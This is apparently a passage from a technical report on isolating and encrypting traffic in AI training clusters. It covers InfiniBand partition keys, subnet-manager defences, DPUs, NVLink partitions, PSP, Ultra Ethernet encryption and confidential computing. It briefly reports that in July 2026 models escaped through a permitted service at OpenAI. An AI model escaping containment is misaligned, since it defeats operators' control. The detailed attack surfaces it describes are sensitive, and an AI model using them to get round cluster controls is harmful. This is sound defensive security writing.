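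Alam and colleagues describe this design in detail but measured very little. They completed the work in less than six months. In their one reported test at scale, 45 trainees at a conference in September 2024 simultaneously logged in and ran notebooks (web pages for writing and running code). They give no figures for login delays or running costs, and no results from attempts to break in. An independent assessment against the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework had not yet been done. Only the first phase of Isambard-AI was running, with 168 of the eventual 5,448 chips.

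The paper also states that the design encrypts all data flowing through it, but this seems to apply only to the access systems. It later acknowledges that few supercomputers encrypt their high-speed networks or parallel file systems, and leaves the performance problems out of scope. Encryption and tenant separation on Isambard-AI itself were still "in progress". The team also found that the zones could confuse people, and expected difficulties as it added services and users.

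The access system has since had much more use. Thousands of people have used the national programme that includes Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Once a project is approved, the programme's portal creates accounts and permissions in seconds. The team has released its certificate authority and SSH software as open source, and other organisations reuse some of the components. This is good evidence that researchers can work with short-lived certificates and federated logins. The university reports no security tests, so how well the system resists an attack is still unknown.

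### OpenAI's accounts of its research clusters

Companies that train the most advanced models have published less about their clusters. In June 2024, OpenAI described a system built on Microsoft's identity service, which assessed the risk of each new session. Kubernetes limited the rights of users and jobs, and jobs could contact only approved outside addresses. Employees requested more rights through an internal service called AccessManager. Access to storage that held sensitive model weights required approval from several people and expired after a set period. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrow roles to employees who might otherwise have asked for broad ones, and people reviewed the suggestions.

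These controls covered people, jobs and outbound connections, but OpenAI did not mention the training fabric. In a later document for partner governments, OpenAI listed "zero-trust architecture" among its protections.

In July 2026, models escaped through a permitted service. OpenAI says in its technical report on the escape that it is building a new architecture on the assumption that any job, service or compute node may be compromised. High-risk jobs get two independent layers of network isolation, one around the job's sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. Further controls are meant to stop jobs from changing their own network boundaries. High-risk code written by models must run in a virtual machine. In 2024, OpenAI used gVisor, which adds isolation to containers, for some higher-risk tasks.

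OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, which are rights that an account keeps even when nobody needs them. The changes delayed research, and in August 2026 a significant number of research jobs were still on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments.

OpenAI has thus adopted the central assumption of zero trust, that an intruder may already be inside. But most of the new network controls restrict what a job can reach outside its own environment. The published plan includes no check on traffic between the accelerators of a single job.

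### Admission to the fabric

"Zero trust" is arguably a misleading name for such systems. Rose and colleagues call for secure communication regardless of location, for all business traffic to pass through at least one enforcement point, and for the organisation to be able to observe all traffic on its network. An open training fabric meets none of these requirements. Isambard-AI's designers and OpenAI describe strong checks on people who enter the cluster, but an intruder with root on a compute node is already past those checks.

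Defenders of zero trust can reply that it has never required a decision about every packet. The architecture Rose and colleagues describe grants access per session, and the check may have happened "sometime recently". After step 4 in the example above, data flows without further requests to the policy engine. On the fabric, the equivalent of a session is a job. Before the job starts, the operator can verify each node's identity and software, then admit it to a network that contains only the job's other nodes. At one millisecond per check, admitting 1,024 nodes would take about a second, once per job.

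Google used a similar method in its offices. When a device connected to the network, it presented a certificate, and a server assigned it to a network based on the device's record. A device that had become untrustworthy went to a quarantine network. Neither step required Google to inspect every later message.

Because an intruder with root controls the node's own firewall, the switches or network cards have to enforce admission.

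The operator also has to be able to disconnect a node after admitting it. Rose and colleagues want checks to continue throughout a session, and a node that was sound when a job started may be compromised a week later. The operator could recheck nodes over the management network during the job and disconnect any that fail. But the accelerators in a job depend on one another, so removing one node usually interrupts all of them. If the last checkpoint was 30 minutes old, a job on 4,096 GPUs would lose about 2,000 GPU-hours of work, plus the time needed to restart. A false alarm would lose just as much, and Google's trouble with its device records suggests that false alarms would occur. Operators therefore have a strong reason to leave a suspicious node connected until they are nearly certain it is compromised.

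Admission control helps more when each job uses a small share of the cluster. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where passengers who have passed the same checkpoint mix freely, and advise making it as small as possible. In a cluster with a hundred jobs, admission control can shrink this area from the whole cluster to a single job, so an intruder on one node can no longer reach the other ninety-nine jobs over the fabric. When one training run fills the cluster, the area is still the whole cluster, and admission control only keeps unknown machines off the fabric.

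## Isolation enforced by switches and network cards

Cloud companies often rent out bare-metal servers, whole machines on which the customer has root access. A firewall in the operating system cannot contain such a customer, who can turn it off. Cloud operators and network makers therefore enforce isolation in equipment the customer does not control: the switches, the network cards and, in some clusters, separate processors on those cards. This hardware already reads every packet's header to decide where to send it, so it can compare one more number without involving any software on the server.

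The approach also suits a company that trains only its own models, because an intruder with root on a compute node has the same powers as a hostile tenant.

### The subnet manager

An InfiniBand network needs a central program, the subnet manager, to set it up. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the subnet manager discovers every switch and network card, gives each port a local address, and establishes the paths between ports. It repeats this discovery regularly to catch changes such as a rebooted server. Only one subnet manager is active at a time, but others can stand by to take over.

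Every switch and network card contains a small agent that carries out the subnet manager's instructions. A compute node therefore cannot set its own address or control which machines it can contact. This makes isolation possible, but also makes the subnet manager a valuable target, because an intruder who controls it can change every boundary on the fabric.

### How a partition key works

A partition is a group of ports that may communicate. The subnet manager gives each port a table of partition keys (P_Keys), with one key for each partition that the port belongs to. A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 bits identify the partition, and the top bit gives the type of membership:

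- A full member (top bit 1) can exchange packets with every member of the partition.
- A limited member (top bit 0) can exchange packets only with full members.

Engineers write these keys in hexadecimal, where setting the top bit adds 0x8000. A full member of partition 5 has the key 0x8005, and a limited member has 0x0005. According to Oracle's *Understand Partition Keys*, there are 32,767 possible partitions, including the default partition, 0x7fff.

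A packet passes several checks on its way from one node to another:

1. A program sets up a queue pair for the connection and chooses a position in its port's P_Key table. It cannot supply a key of its own.
2. The sending card puts the key from that position into the header of each packet.
3. The first switch checks that the sender's port belongs to that partition.
4. The last switch checks the same for the receiver's port.
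5. The receiving card compares the packet's key with the key of the receiving queue pair. It accepts the packet if the lower 15 bits are equal and at least one of the two top bits is 1.

A device that finds a mismatch discards the packet. The sender gets no error message, so the packet appears to have been lost on the way. The switch can also alert the subnet manager, and Oracle investigates these alerts in its cloud.

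The checks in steps 3 and 4 are a second line of defence. An early IETF slide deck, *InfiniBand Partitioning*, lists partition checks as mandatory in network cards but optional in switches. If only the cards check, isolation depends on every card running firmware that has not been tampered with. Oracle's cards install only signed firmware, and its switches drop any packet whose key does not match the port's settings.

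### Two tenants with shared storage

Suppose tenants A and B each rent two compute nodes, and both use the same two storage servers. The operator creates partition 1 for A, partition 2 for B and partition 3 for storage. Compute nodes are full members of their tenant's partition but only limited members of the storage partition.

| Machines | Key for tenant's partition | Key for storage partition |
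|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0x8001 | 0x0003 |
| B1 and B2 | 0x8002 | 0x0003 |
| Storage servers S1 and S2 | None | 0x8003 |

A1 can reach A2 through partition 1, where both are full members. It can also reach S1 through partition 3, because S1's key has the top bit set. S1's replies carry the key 0x8003, which A1 accepts for the same reason.

Suppose an intruder on A1 tries to contact B1. A packet with key 0x8001 fails because B1 does not belong to partition 1. A packet with key 0x0003 has the right partition number, but A1 and B1 are both limited members, so the hardware discards it. S1 and S2 can still copy data to each other, since both are full members.

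If the compute nodes were full members of partition 3, A1 could reach B1 through it. Oracle's *Implementing InfiniBand Partitioning across OVM RAC Clusters* explains that database servers in its Exadata machines used to join the storage partition as full members, so a server in one cluster could contact a server in another. A patch in October 2016 allowed administrators to make the servers limited members instead.

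Even with the right keys, the storage servers remain a shared risk, because an intruder who controls S1 can contact both tenants' nodes. The partition also determines only whether A1 can reach S1, not which files A1 may open. To protect B's checkpoints from an intruder with root on A1, the operator also needs separate file systems or a file server that authenticates each tenant.

The default partition works like the storage partition. Every port belongs to it so that the subnet manager can reach every device. The subnet manager should be a full member and the compute nodes limited members. If the nodes are full members, they can all contact one another through the default partition, whatever other partitions the operator has created.

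### Keys for management, queues and memory

The partition check does not apply to the subnet manager's configuration packets. InfiniBand protects those with a separate key, and has other keys for particular kinds of traffic.

| Key | Where it is used | What the hardware checks |
|---|---|---|
| Management key (M_Key) | Subnet manager's instructions | Whether the sender may configure this device |
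| Partition key (P_Key) | All other packets | Whether both ends may communicate |
| Queue key (Q_Key) | Messages sent without a connection | Whether the sender takes part in this service |
| Remote memory key (R_Key) | RDMA reads and writes from other machines | Whether the sender may use this region of memory |
| Local memory key (L_Key) | A program's requests to its own card | Whether the program may use this region of memory |

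The queue and memory keys operate within a partition. A1 and A2 may exchange packets, but A2's card still rejects an RDMA write without a valid R_Key. The card also links each R_Key to a specific set of queue pairs, so it rejects a valid key that arrives over the wrong connection. NVIDIA states that the R_Key check is built into the chip and that even an attacker with root cannot switch it off. An attacker may still be able to pass the check, and researchers have hijacked RDMA connections.

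All these keys are access tokens. The device compares the number in a packet with the number it has stored, and accepts the packet if they match. It does not encrypt the data or verify a signature, so someone who controls a switch, for instance, can read both the keys and the data. NVIDIA's marketing blurs this point by describing tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated" in a 2026 announcement of new security settings. According to its own technical guide, however, InfiniBand keys play no part in cryptographic operations.

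### Defending the subnet manager from tenants

Partitions are only as reliable as the system that assigns them. Oracle had to defend that system against tenants who have root access, and its account describes three kinds of attack.

In one attack, a tenant impersonates another machine. The subnet manager identifies members of a partition by GUID, a 64-bit number stored on each network card. Oracle found that a tenant with root access can change these numbers, although NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* calls them "hard-coded" and spoofing "nearly impossible". NVIDIA's technical guide also warns that an untrusted card could report a false GUID. The subnet manager detects when two cards report the same GUID, but Oracle found that it may then disable both, which would let an attacker take a victim offline.

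Oracle solves this with a file that lists every cable in the fabric and the GUID expected at each end. Its manufacturing teams record the GUIDs while testing the racks. If a card reports another card's GUID, the subnet manager disables only the port where that GUID does not belong. A wrong entry could cut off a healthy server, so Oracle has automated the updates needed when technicians replace parts.

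A tenant could also pretend to be the subnet manager and send instructions to other devices. The management key is meant to stop this. According to Oracle, most operators use one key for the whole network, so an intruder who learned it could reconfigure every device. Oracle gives each device its own key and replaces the keys daily. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends a separate key for each port, replaced every 24 hours.

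When a device receives an instruction with the wrong management key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits for a reply (60 seconds in NVIDIA's recommended settings). If no reply arrives, the device stops requiring the key so that a new subnet manager can take over after a failure. An attacker might exploit this during an outage, so Oracle also turns on a firewall in each tenant's network card that prevents the server from sending any subnet-management packets. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before handing over the server.

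A tenant could flood the subnet manager with legitimate-looking requests, so Oracle limits the rate of requests from each node and across the whole network.

Oracle reports that it found little public guidance on running InfiniBand with hostile tenants. It worked with its hardware supplier, joined the InfiniBand trade association to get the specifications, and tested the controls in its own laboratory, but it has not published the results. Its account is good evidence of what a careful operator has to configure, but weaker evidence that those controls withstand attack.

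### NVIDIA's 2026 security profiles

NVIDIA acknowledges that operators underuse InfiniBand's security features, and attributes this to InfiniBand being less widely understood than Ethernet. In 2026 it added three ready-made profiles to Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), its software for running InfiniBand networks:

- **General** provides a basic configuration for a cluster with one tenant.
- **Bare Metal Cloud** separates tenants with partition keys.
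- **Secured Bare Metal Cloud** adds random keys for every type of management message, access control based on GUIDs, stricter rules for requests to the subnet manager, and rate limits.

NVIDIA claims the profiles cut configuration time from hours or days to minutes. UFM can also check the settings, list errors and give the network a security score. These checks should help catch mistakes such as leaving compute nodes as full members of the default partition, although a good score means only that the settings match NVIDIA's recommendations.

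Oracle's experience suggests that partition keys alone are not enough when tenants have root, so the Secured profile suits a bare-metal cloud better. It is also the better choice for a company that expects intruders to gain root on its own nodes, even though a single-tenant cluster would fall under the General profile by NVIDIA's labels.

### Virtual networks on Ethernet

Ethernet networks have an older equivalent of the partition, the virtual local area network (VLAN). A switch adds a 12-bit number to each packet and delivers the packet only to ports with the same number. Twelve bits allow about 4,000 VLANs, and the operator has to configure each one on every switch along the path.

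Large clouds more often use VXLAN, which wraps the tenant's packet inside another packet. The outer packet carries a 24-bit network number, enough for about 16 million virtual networks, and the switches in between read only the outer addresses. NVIDIA's *VPC Network Virtualization* describes a version for AI clusters in which a data processing unit (DPU) in each server does the wrapping:

1. The operator's controller gives tenant A's virtual network a number.
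2. The DPU in each of A's servers fetches this configuration, which it checks for every 30 seconds, and creates a separate routing table for the network.
3. The DPUs announce their servers' addresses to one another, tagged with the network's number. By default, each DPU accepts only announcements with its own network's tag.
4. When A1 sends a packet to A2, A1's DPU finds A2 in the routing table, wraps the packet and sends it to A2's DPU, which unwraps it.
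5. If A1 sends a packet to B1, the DPU finds no route to B1 in A's table, so the packet goes nowhere.

The DPU also applies access lists, rules that allow or block traffic by address, protocol or port. One list stops tenants from reaching the management networks. Since the DPUs do all this work, the operator does not have to reconfigure the switches whenever a tenant arrives or leaves.

The separation is only as strict as the routing rules. An operator can let routes pass between a tenant's network and the underlying physical network, for example to give the tenant internet access. NVIDIA advises against the simplest form of this when tenant isolation is a security requirement.

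Oracle enforces tenant isolation at the switch port in its Ethernet training fabrics. A server cannot access the fabric until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network. The switch then assigns the port to the tenant's cluster. The authentication servers are on a separate network, so an unauthenticated server cannot attack them over the fabric. InfiniBand has no equivalent, because the subnet manager must communicate with a card before configuring it.

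AWS controls its fast network adapter with security groups, its version of access lists. A machine can use the adapter's bypass of the operating system only if it belongs to a group that allows all traffic between its members, according to AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance*. A customer can therefore choose which machines join the group, but cannot filter the fast traffic between them.

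### A separate computer on the network card

A DPU has its own processor, memory and operating system. It sits between the server and the network, so every packet has to pass through it, and the operator can manage it without logging in to the server.

Checking every packet in software would be too slow for a training cluster. NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs therefore have a slow path and a fast path, which NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes. The first packet of a new connection takes the slow path through the DPU's processor, where software decides whether to allow it. The software then writes a rule into a small hardware switch on the card. Later packets take the fast path, where the switch applies that rule without involving the processor. In an all-to-all exchange among 1,024 accelerators, each one would need at least 1,023 software decisions when the job starts, but none for the millions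 of transfers that follow.

The DPU protects against a compromised server only in the right mode:

| Mode | Who controls the network card | What root on the server can do |
|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The server | Use and configure it like an ordinary network card |
| DPU mode | The DPU's own software | Switch the card to NIC mode, unless the operator has blocked this |
| Zero Trust mode | The DPU's own software, with the server locked out | Send and receive permitted traffic |

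Zero Trust mode removes the server's control over the card. The operator can use it to stop the server from replacing the card's firmware, reading its hardware counters or taking control of its port, and the server cannot turn the mode off. Despite its name, the mode does not check identity at every request.

DPUs have mostly protected the front-end network. Training traffic usually leaves the server through separate, faster cards, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs. The BlueField-3 versions ship in NIC mode. A cluster can therefore have a well-protected front end and a training fabric whose cards the host servers control.

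NVIDIA announced BlueField Astra in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin racks. Each BlueField-4 DPU has a direct connection to the ConnectX-9 SuperNICs in the same server. The operator sends its rules to the DPU over a separate management port, and the DPU programs them into the SuperNICs, which enforce them in hardware. Tenants can send data through the SuperNICs but cannot configure them. NVIDIA claims that this prevents tenants from altering network policies and stops lateral movement. The design supports the first claim if the DPU itself is secure. The second claim is too broad, because an intruder can still move between machines that the policy allows to communicate.

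### Dividing the accelerator links

NVLink joins the 72 GPUs in a rack through its own switches, so neither partition keys nor DPUs affect it. If two tenants share a rack, the operator has to divide NVLink separately.

NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives an example of splitting a rack in half. All 72 GPUs start in a default partition. The administrator deletes it, creates two empty partitions and assigns 36 GPUs to each. The NVLink switches then block connections between the halves. A GPU can belong to only one partition, and no partition can extend beyond the GPUs that NVLink joins. NVLink partitions have no equivalent of limited membership, so tenants cannot share a GPU the way they share a storage server.

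Changing these partitions disrupts running jobs. NVIDIA tells administrators to schedule a maintenance window, pause users' work and reset the GPUs afterwards, so giving every short job its own NVLink partition would waste a lot of computing time. NVIDIA suggests that many sites do not need hardware partitions, because the scheduler and IMEX, the software that manages memory sharing between servers over NVLink, often provide enough isolation. That may be true where the concern is colleagues interfering with one another by accident, but it is less reassuring if an intruder has root, since IMEX runs on the compute nodes. Operators can avoid the problem by giving each tenant whole racks.

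### Creating and removing partitions

Operators of large clusters cannot assign partitions by hand. NVIDIA's Infra Controller automates the work for bare-metal servers, and NVIDIA documents how it handles InfiniBand:

1. A tenant asks for a partition. The controller takes an unused P_Key from a pool that the operator has set aside.
2. The tenant attaches its servers' InfiniBand ports to the partition. The controller checks that the partition belongs to that tenant.
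3. A monitoring program compares the requested memberships with those in UFM, by default every 60 seconds, and adds any missing ports.
4. The controller marks a server as ready only when the actual settings match the requested ones.
5. When the tenant releases a server, the monitor removes its ports from the partition.
6. Until UFM confirms the removal, an alert on the server prevents the controller from giving it to another tenant.

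NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* extends the rule in step 4 to Ethernet and NVLink, so a server is not ready until every network it uses has the right settings. The controller reports a released server as deleted only after the server has left all its partitions. On Ethernet, a server without a known tenant stays on an administrative network. These rules prevent the common error of giving a new tenant a server that can still reach the previous tenant's machines.

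The monitor also reverses changes made directly in UFM, but an unauthorised change could last up to a minute. A 400 Gb/s link can carry the 140 GB of weights from the earlier example in 2.8 seconds, so the monitor is useful for correcting mistakes but too slow to stop a thief who controls UFM. Access to UFM therefore needs at least as much protection as access to the weights.

A company with one tenant may prefer a partition for each job. NVIDIA's *UFM SLURM Integration* describes how UFM can work with the Slurm scheduler to do this. One script adds a job's nodes to a partition before the job starts, and another removes them when the job ends. In dynamic mode, each job's key comes from its job number. In static mode, the default, every job uses the same key, so the jobs are not isolated from one another.

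Dynamic mode has to reuse keys because job numbers keep growing but only 32,766 keys are available. Two jobs whose numbers differ by 32,766 could receive the same key. If the software does not check whether a key is in use, a training run that lasts for months could share a partition with a later job.

### Oracle's boundary and NVIDIA's

Oracle's three networks (a front-end network, a cluster network for RDMA and an accelerator interconnect) correspond closely to the Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink networks that NVIDIA's controller manages. The two designs differ mainly in how servers join the training fabric and how much each partition contains.

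| | Oracle, Ethernet | Oracle, InfiniBand | NVIDIA's controller, InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a server joins | Authenticates to the switch | Must match the list of cables and GUIDs | Subnet manager configures it; the list is optional |
| What enforces the boundary | The network | Network card and switch | Network card and switch |
| What the boundary contains | One compute cluster | One compute cluster | Any group of servers the tenant chooses |

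Oracle gives each compute cluster its own partition. If a customer runs ten jobs on one cluster, an intruder in any of them can send packets to the nodes running the other nine. NVIDIA's controller lets tenants create several partitions, typically one for each workload. NVIDIA's *Networking Integrations* confirms that servers in different partitions cannot communicate, even if they belong to the same tenant. A company could use this to separate a sensitive training run from routine experiments, but it would have to move servers between partitions as its needs change.

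### Traffic inside one job

Neither design restricts traffic within a job, so the nodes in a training run that fills the cluster can reach one another as freely as they can under zoning or zero trust. Limited membership does not help, because the nodes in a job have to exchange data with one another.

An operator could in principle create smaller partitions that follow the job's communication pattern. For example, engineers might arrange 1,024 accelerators in a 32-by-32 grid, with each exchanging data only within its own row and column. A partition for every row and column would then let each accelerator reach 62 others instead of 1,023. But an intruder could still reach any of the other 961 in two steps, by first compromising the accelerator that shares a row with the starting point and a column with the target. The partitions would also have to change whenever engineers rearranged the job,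 and they would not help with an all-to-all exchange across the whole cluster.

An intruder may be able to obtain useful data without breaking any rule. During a normal all-reduce, a compromised node receives gradients from other accelerators, and the switches and network cards deliver every packet because it carries the right partition key.

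## Encrypting the traffic between accelerators

Partition keys and virtual networks leave data readable to anyone who controls a switch or taps a cable. Some engineers therefore want to encrypt the data before it enters the network, so that an attacker who controls a switch could delay or drop packets but not read or alter the data in them.

Ordinary RDMA packets on Ethernet carry checksums, as *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who alters a packet can compute a new one. Encryption replaces the checksum with a check that requires a secret key. In AES-GCM, the cipher most of these schemes use, the sender combines the data with the key and an initialisation vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key. This produces the encrypted data and a tag, a short code that only someone with the key can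 compute. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the packet if the tags don't match.

### Why TLS does not fit RDMA

RDMA bypasses the software that TLS needs at the receiving end. Moving TLS into the network card doesn't solve the problem. In *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) explain that TLS ties the card's record of each connection closely to the kernel's, and that it works only over TCP. RDMA on Ethernet uses UDP, which does not guarantee delivery or order. TLS also expects an ordered stream, but some newer networks spread one connection's packets over many paths, so they arrive out of order.

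The network card therefore has to encrypt each packet separately. In sRDMA, an early research design, programs connect to an agent on a smart network card, whose processors encrypt the data and add an authentication code to the RDMA header. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) lists sRDMA among the defences against packet injection. Heer and colleagues also argue for encrypting in the card, because this keeps the speed gained by bypassing the operating system.

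### Encrypting each link or each pair of hosts

MACsec encrypts each link separately. The ports at the two ends share a key, and each switch along the path decrypts a packet on arrival and encrypts it again for the next link, so the packet is readable inside every switch it crosses. MACsec therefore protects against someone who taps a cable, but not against someone who controls a switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* notes that MACsec can handle terabits per second but lacks features that large training fabrics need.

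IPsec can encrypt traffic from one host to another, so the switches in between can read only the outer headers. Google considered it for its data centres but rejected it, partly because the network card has to store the encryption state of every connection. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh calculate that 10 million connections, at 256 bytes in each direction, would take up 5 GB, which is far more than an affordable card can hold.

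Google designed the PSP Security Protocol (PSP) so that the receiving card does not have to store these keys:

1. The receiving card holds a secret device key that no software can read.
2. For each new connection, the card derives a key from the device key and an index number, and gives both the derived key and the number to its host.
3. The host passes them to the sender over another secure channel. PSP does not specify which one.
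4. The sender's software supplies the key to its own card along with each packet. The card encrypts the packet and writes the index number in the header.
5. The receiving card derives the key again from the number and decrypts the packet.

The receiving card needs the same small amount of memory however many connections it has. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, operators usually replace the device key every day. The card keeps the previous key so that existing connections still work, but programs are expected to reconnect before the next replacement. A month-long training run would therefore have to renew its connections about 30 times.

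Google uses PSP to encrypt traffic within and between its data centres. *The Computer System Trail* reports that many RDMA cards include hardware encryption such as PSP, but Linux supports PSP only for TCP, which RDMA does not use. An operator who wants to encrypt a training fabric with PSP therefore probably has to rely on the card maker's own software.

### One key for a whole job

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, a group of networking and computing companies, has designed a new transport protocol with an optional security layer for AI clusters. Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) defines a secure domain as a group of network endpoints that share a secret key. An operator can create one domain for each job. A program called the secure domain management entity, here called the key manager, admits endpoints and distributes and replaces the key.

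Endpoints can use the shared key in three ways:

- **Direct.** Every endpoint encrypts with the same key.
- **Cluster.** Each sender derives its own key from the shared key and its identifier. Every receiver can derive the same key, so it does not have to store one for each sender.
- **Client-server.** A server derives a different key for each client, and a client never receives the server's own key. Clients can exchange data with the server but cannot read one another's traffic.

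The client-server mode would suit the shared storage servers from the previous section, which must serve two tenants without exposing either's data to the other.

A key is safe only for a limited number of packets. The consortium settled on a limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, or about 134 million to 24 billion, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending 4-kilobyte packets at 400 Gb/s would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in 33 minutes, so the cluster mode can derive a new key automatically as the packet count rises.

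The key manager can also replace the shared key without stopping the job. It distributes a new key, and every endpoint accepts both keys for a short time before dropping the old one. The manager can expel a compromised node by leaving it out of this exchange. The node can't read later traffic, but losing it still interrupts the job.

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) calls this a "zero trust" model because it treats the switches as untrusted. The switches can still mark packets to signal congestion, and the endpoints cannot verify these marks. A hostile switch could use false marks to slow a job down, though not to read or change its data. The endpoints in a job, however, trust one another completely, and the specification provides no security isolation between processes in the same job or domain.

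### How many keys a job needs

If all N endpoints in a job communicate with each other, giving each pair its own key takes N(N − 1)/2 keys. PSP needs twice as many because it uses a separate key for each direction.

| Method | Formula | 1,024 endpoints | 100,000 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key per link, with two layers of switches | About 2N | 2,048 | 200,000 |
| One key per pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 523,776 | About 5 billion |
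| One key per pair and direction | N(N − 1) | 1,047,552 | About 10 billion |
| One key per sender, derived from a shared key | N | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| One key per job | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No single card holds all the pairwise keys, so these totals overstate the burden on each card. At Google's 512 bytes per connection, a card in the smaller job would need about 0.5 MB, and a card in the larger one about 51 MB. The larger figure is a serious burden for a network card, and it multiplies if each pair opens several connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft *EESP Stateless Encryption* (2026) proposes deriving keys in a similar way to PSP and gives communication within supercomputer clusters as one use.

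Group keys save memory but increase the damage from a leak. An intruder who extracts a pairwise key can read the traffic between two endpoints, while one who extracts a job's shared key can read any of the job's traffic they capture and forge packets from any member. Ultra Ethernet therefore requires the card to keep its keys separate from the parts that users can reach. How well a card does this depends on its maker and on whether the host server can reconfigure it.

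### Encrypting inside the accelerator

When the network card encrypts the traffic, the data is still readable in the server's memory and on its way from the accelerator to the card, where an intruder with root access to the server can copy it. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the server's administrator cannot read. The job runs in a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and the GPU encrypts everything it sends out.

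Before it trusts a GPU with secrets, the operator needs attestation, which is signed evidence of the GPU's identity and of the software it is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe this process. Combined with an Ultra Ethernet secure domain, it could work as follows:

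1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA builds a private signing key into the GPU, where no software can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also closes its protected memory to the CPU and to other GPUs.
3. The GPU driver in the virtual machine agrees on a secret session key with the GPU. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even from someone who watches every message.
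4. The GPU signs a report on its hardware and firmware, and the CPU produces one on the virtual machine.
5. A verification service compares both reports with known good values.
6. If they match, the operator releases the job's secrets to the virtual machine, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights. The GPU can then run the job's programs.
7. The key manager gives the server's network card an identifier and the key for the job's secure domain.
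8. Once every card in the job has the current settings, they can start to send.
9. When the job ends, the GPU clears its memory and the session keys are gone.

The operator would have to connect the sixth and seventh steps, because the Ultra Ethernet specification does not define how the key manager communicates with the cards or require the manager to wait for a GPU's report. Attestation also usually happens only once, at the start, so it would not detect someone compromising the virtual machine a week later.

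Confidential mode also blocks other devices from protected memory by default, but RDMA requires the network card to read that memory directly. The TDISP standard lets a virtual machine admit a device to its protected environment after verifying it. Ultra Ethernet's designers intend their security layer to work with TDISP, since network encryption does not protect the path between the card and memory.

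The four places for encryption leave different people able to read the data:

| Encryption covers | Who holds the keys | A compromised switch can read | Root on one server can read | A malicious administrator can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each link (MACsec) | The two ports on the link | All data passing through it | That server's data | All data, by controlling the switches |
| Each pair of hosts (IPsec, PSP) | The two hosts and their cards | Addresses, packet sizes and timing | That server's data | Data on any server they control |
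| Each job (Ultra Ethernet) | The key manager and every card in the job | Addresses, packet sizes and timing | That server's data, or the whole job's if the card leaks its key | The whole job's traffic, by controlling the key manager |
| The accelerator (confidential computing) | The GPUs and the confidential virtual machine | Addresses, packet sizes and timing | Encrypted data only | Encrypted data only |

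The last row assumes that every link a GPU uses is encrypted, which is often not the case.

### What current hardware offers

On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, a confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs in a server, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware for NVLink, but software support came later. A user who asked on NVIDIA's forum why NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs was told that a later release would support it. Another post in the thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, confirms that it works with driver version 590.

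NVIDIA documents this Blackwell mode for up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin extends the protection to a full rack and, according to VentureBeat, encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA lists the platform's chips as in full production. A job that spans many racks still needs separate encryption on the training fabric.

Ultra Ethernet's security layer is less mature. Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* is a ready-made circuit design that chip makers can license, and Broadcom (2026) includes the protocol's group keys in an overview of security options for AI networks. Neither source shows that anyone has used the layer in a large training cluster. The specification also still needs clarification. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) clarify how endpoints in direct mode create the mask that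 randomises each IV. Two cards that created the mask differently could not decrypt each other's packets.

### Encrypted links in a guarded building

The most demanding proposal for encryption is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that requires accelerators in weight enclaves to encrypt all data on the links between chips, including NVLink. Weight enclaves are isolated areas that hold the systems with direct access to protected weights. The draft describes how to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations.

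The draft also aims to remove the host server from the chain of trust. Accelerators must verify one another's identity without the host's help and keep their keys where the host cannot reach them. An accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and encrypt the results before restoring that access. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Because such an attacker might tamper with equipment before delivery, Thiergart and colleagues do not want the secrecy of the weights to depend on every server and cable being free of tampering.

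Current hardware falls short of this. Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that a compromised host could leak data through a sequence of authorised operations, and they list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

The counter-argument is that encrypting the links adds little in a building as well guarded as the draft requires. Visitors need an escort, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone enters through interlocking doors. A spy would have to get past all this to tap an NVLink connection. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, adds that the spy would need an analyser for a proprietary protocol and would probably have to modify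 the circuit board, which might disrupt the signal enough for someone to notice. The reply describes the unencrypted Hopper links as a deliberate trade of security for performance.

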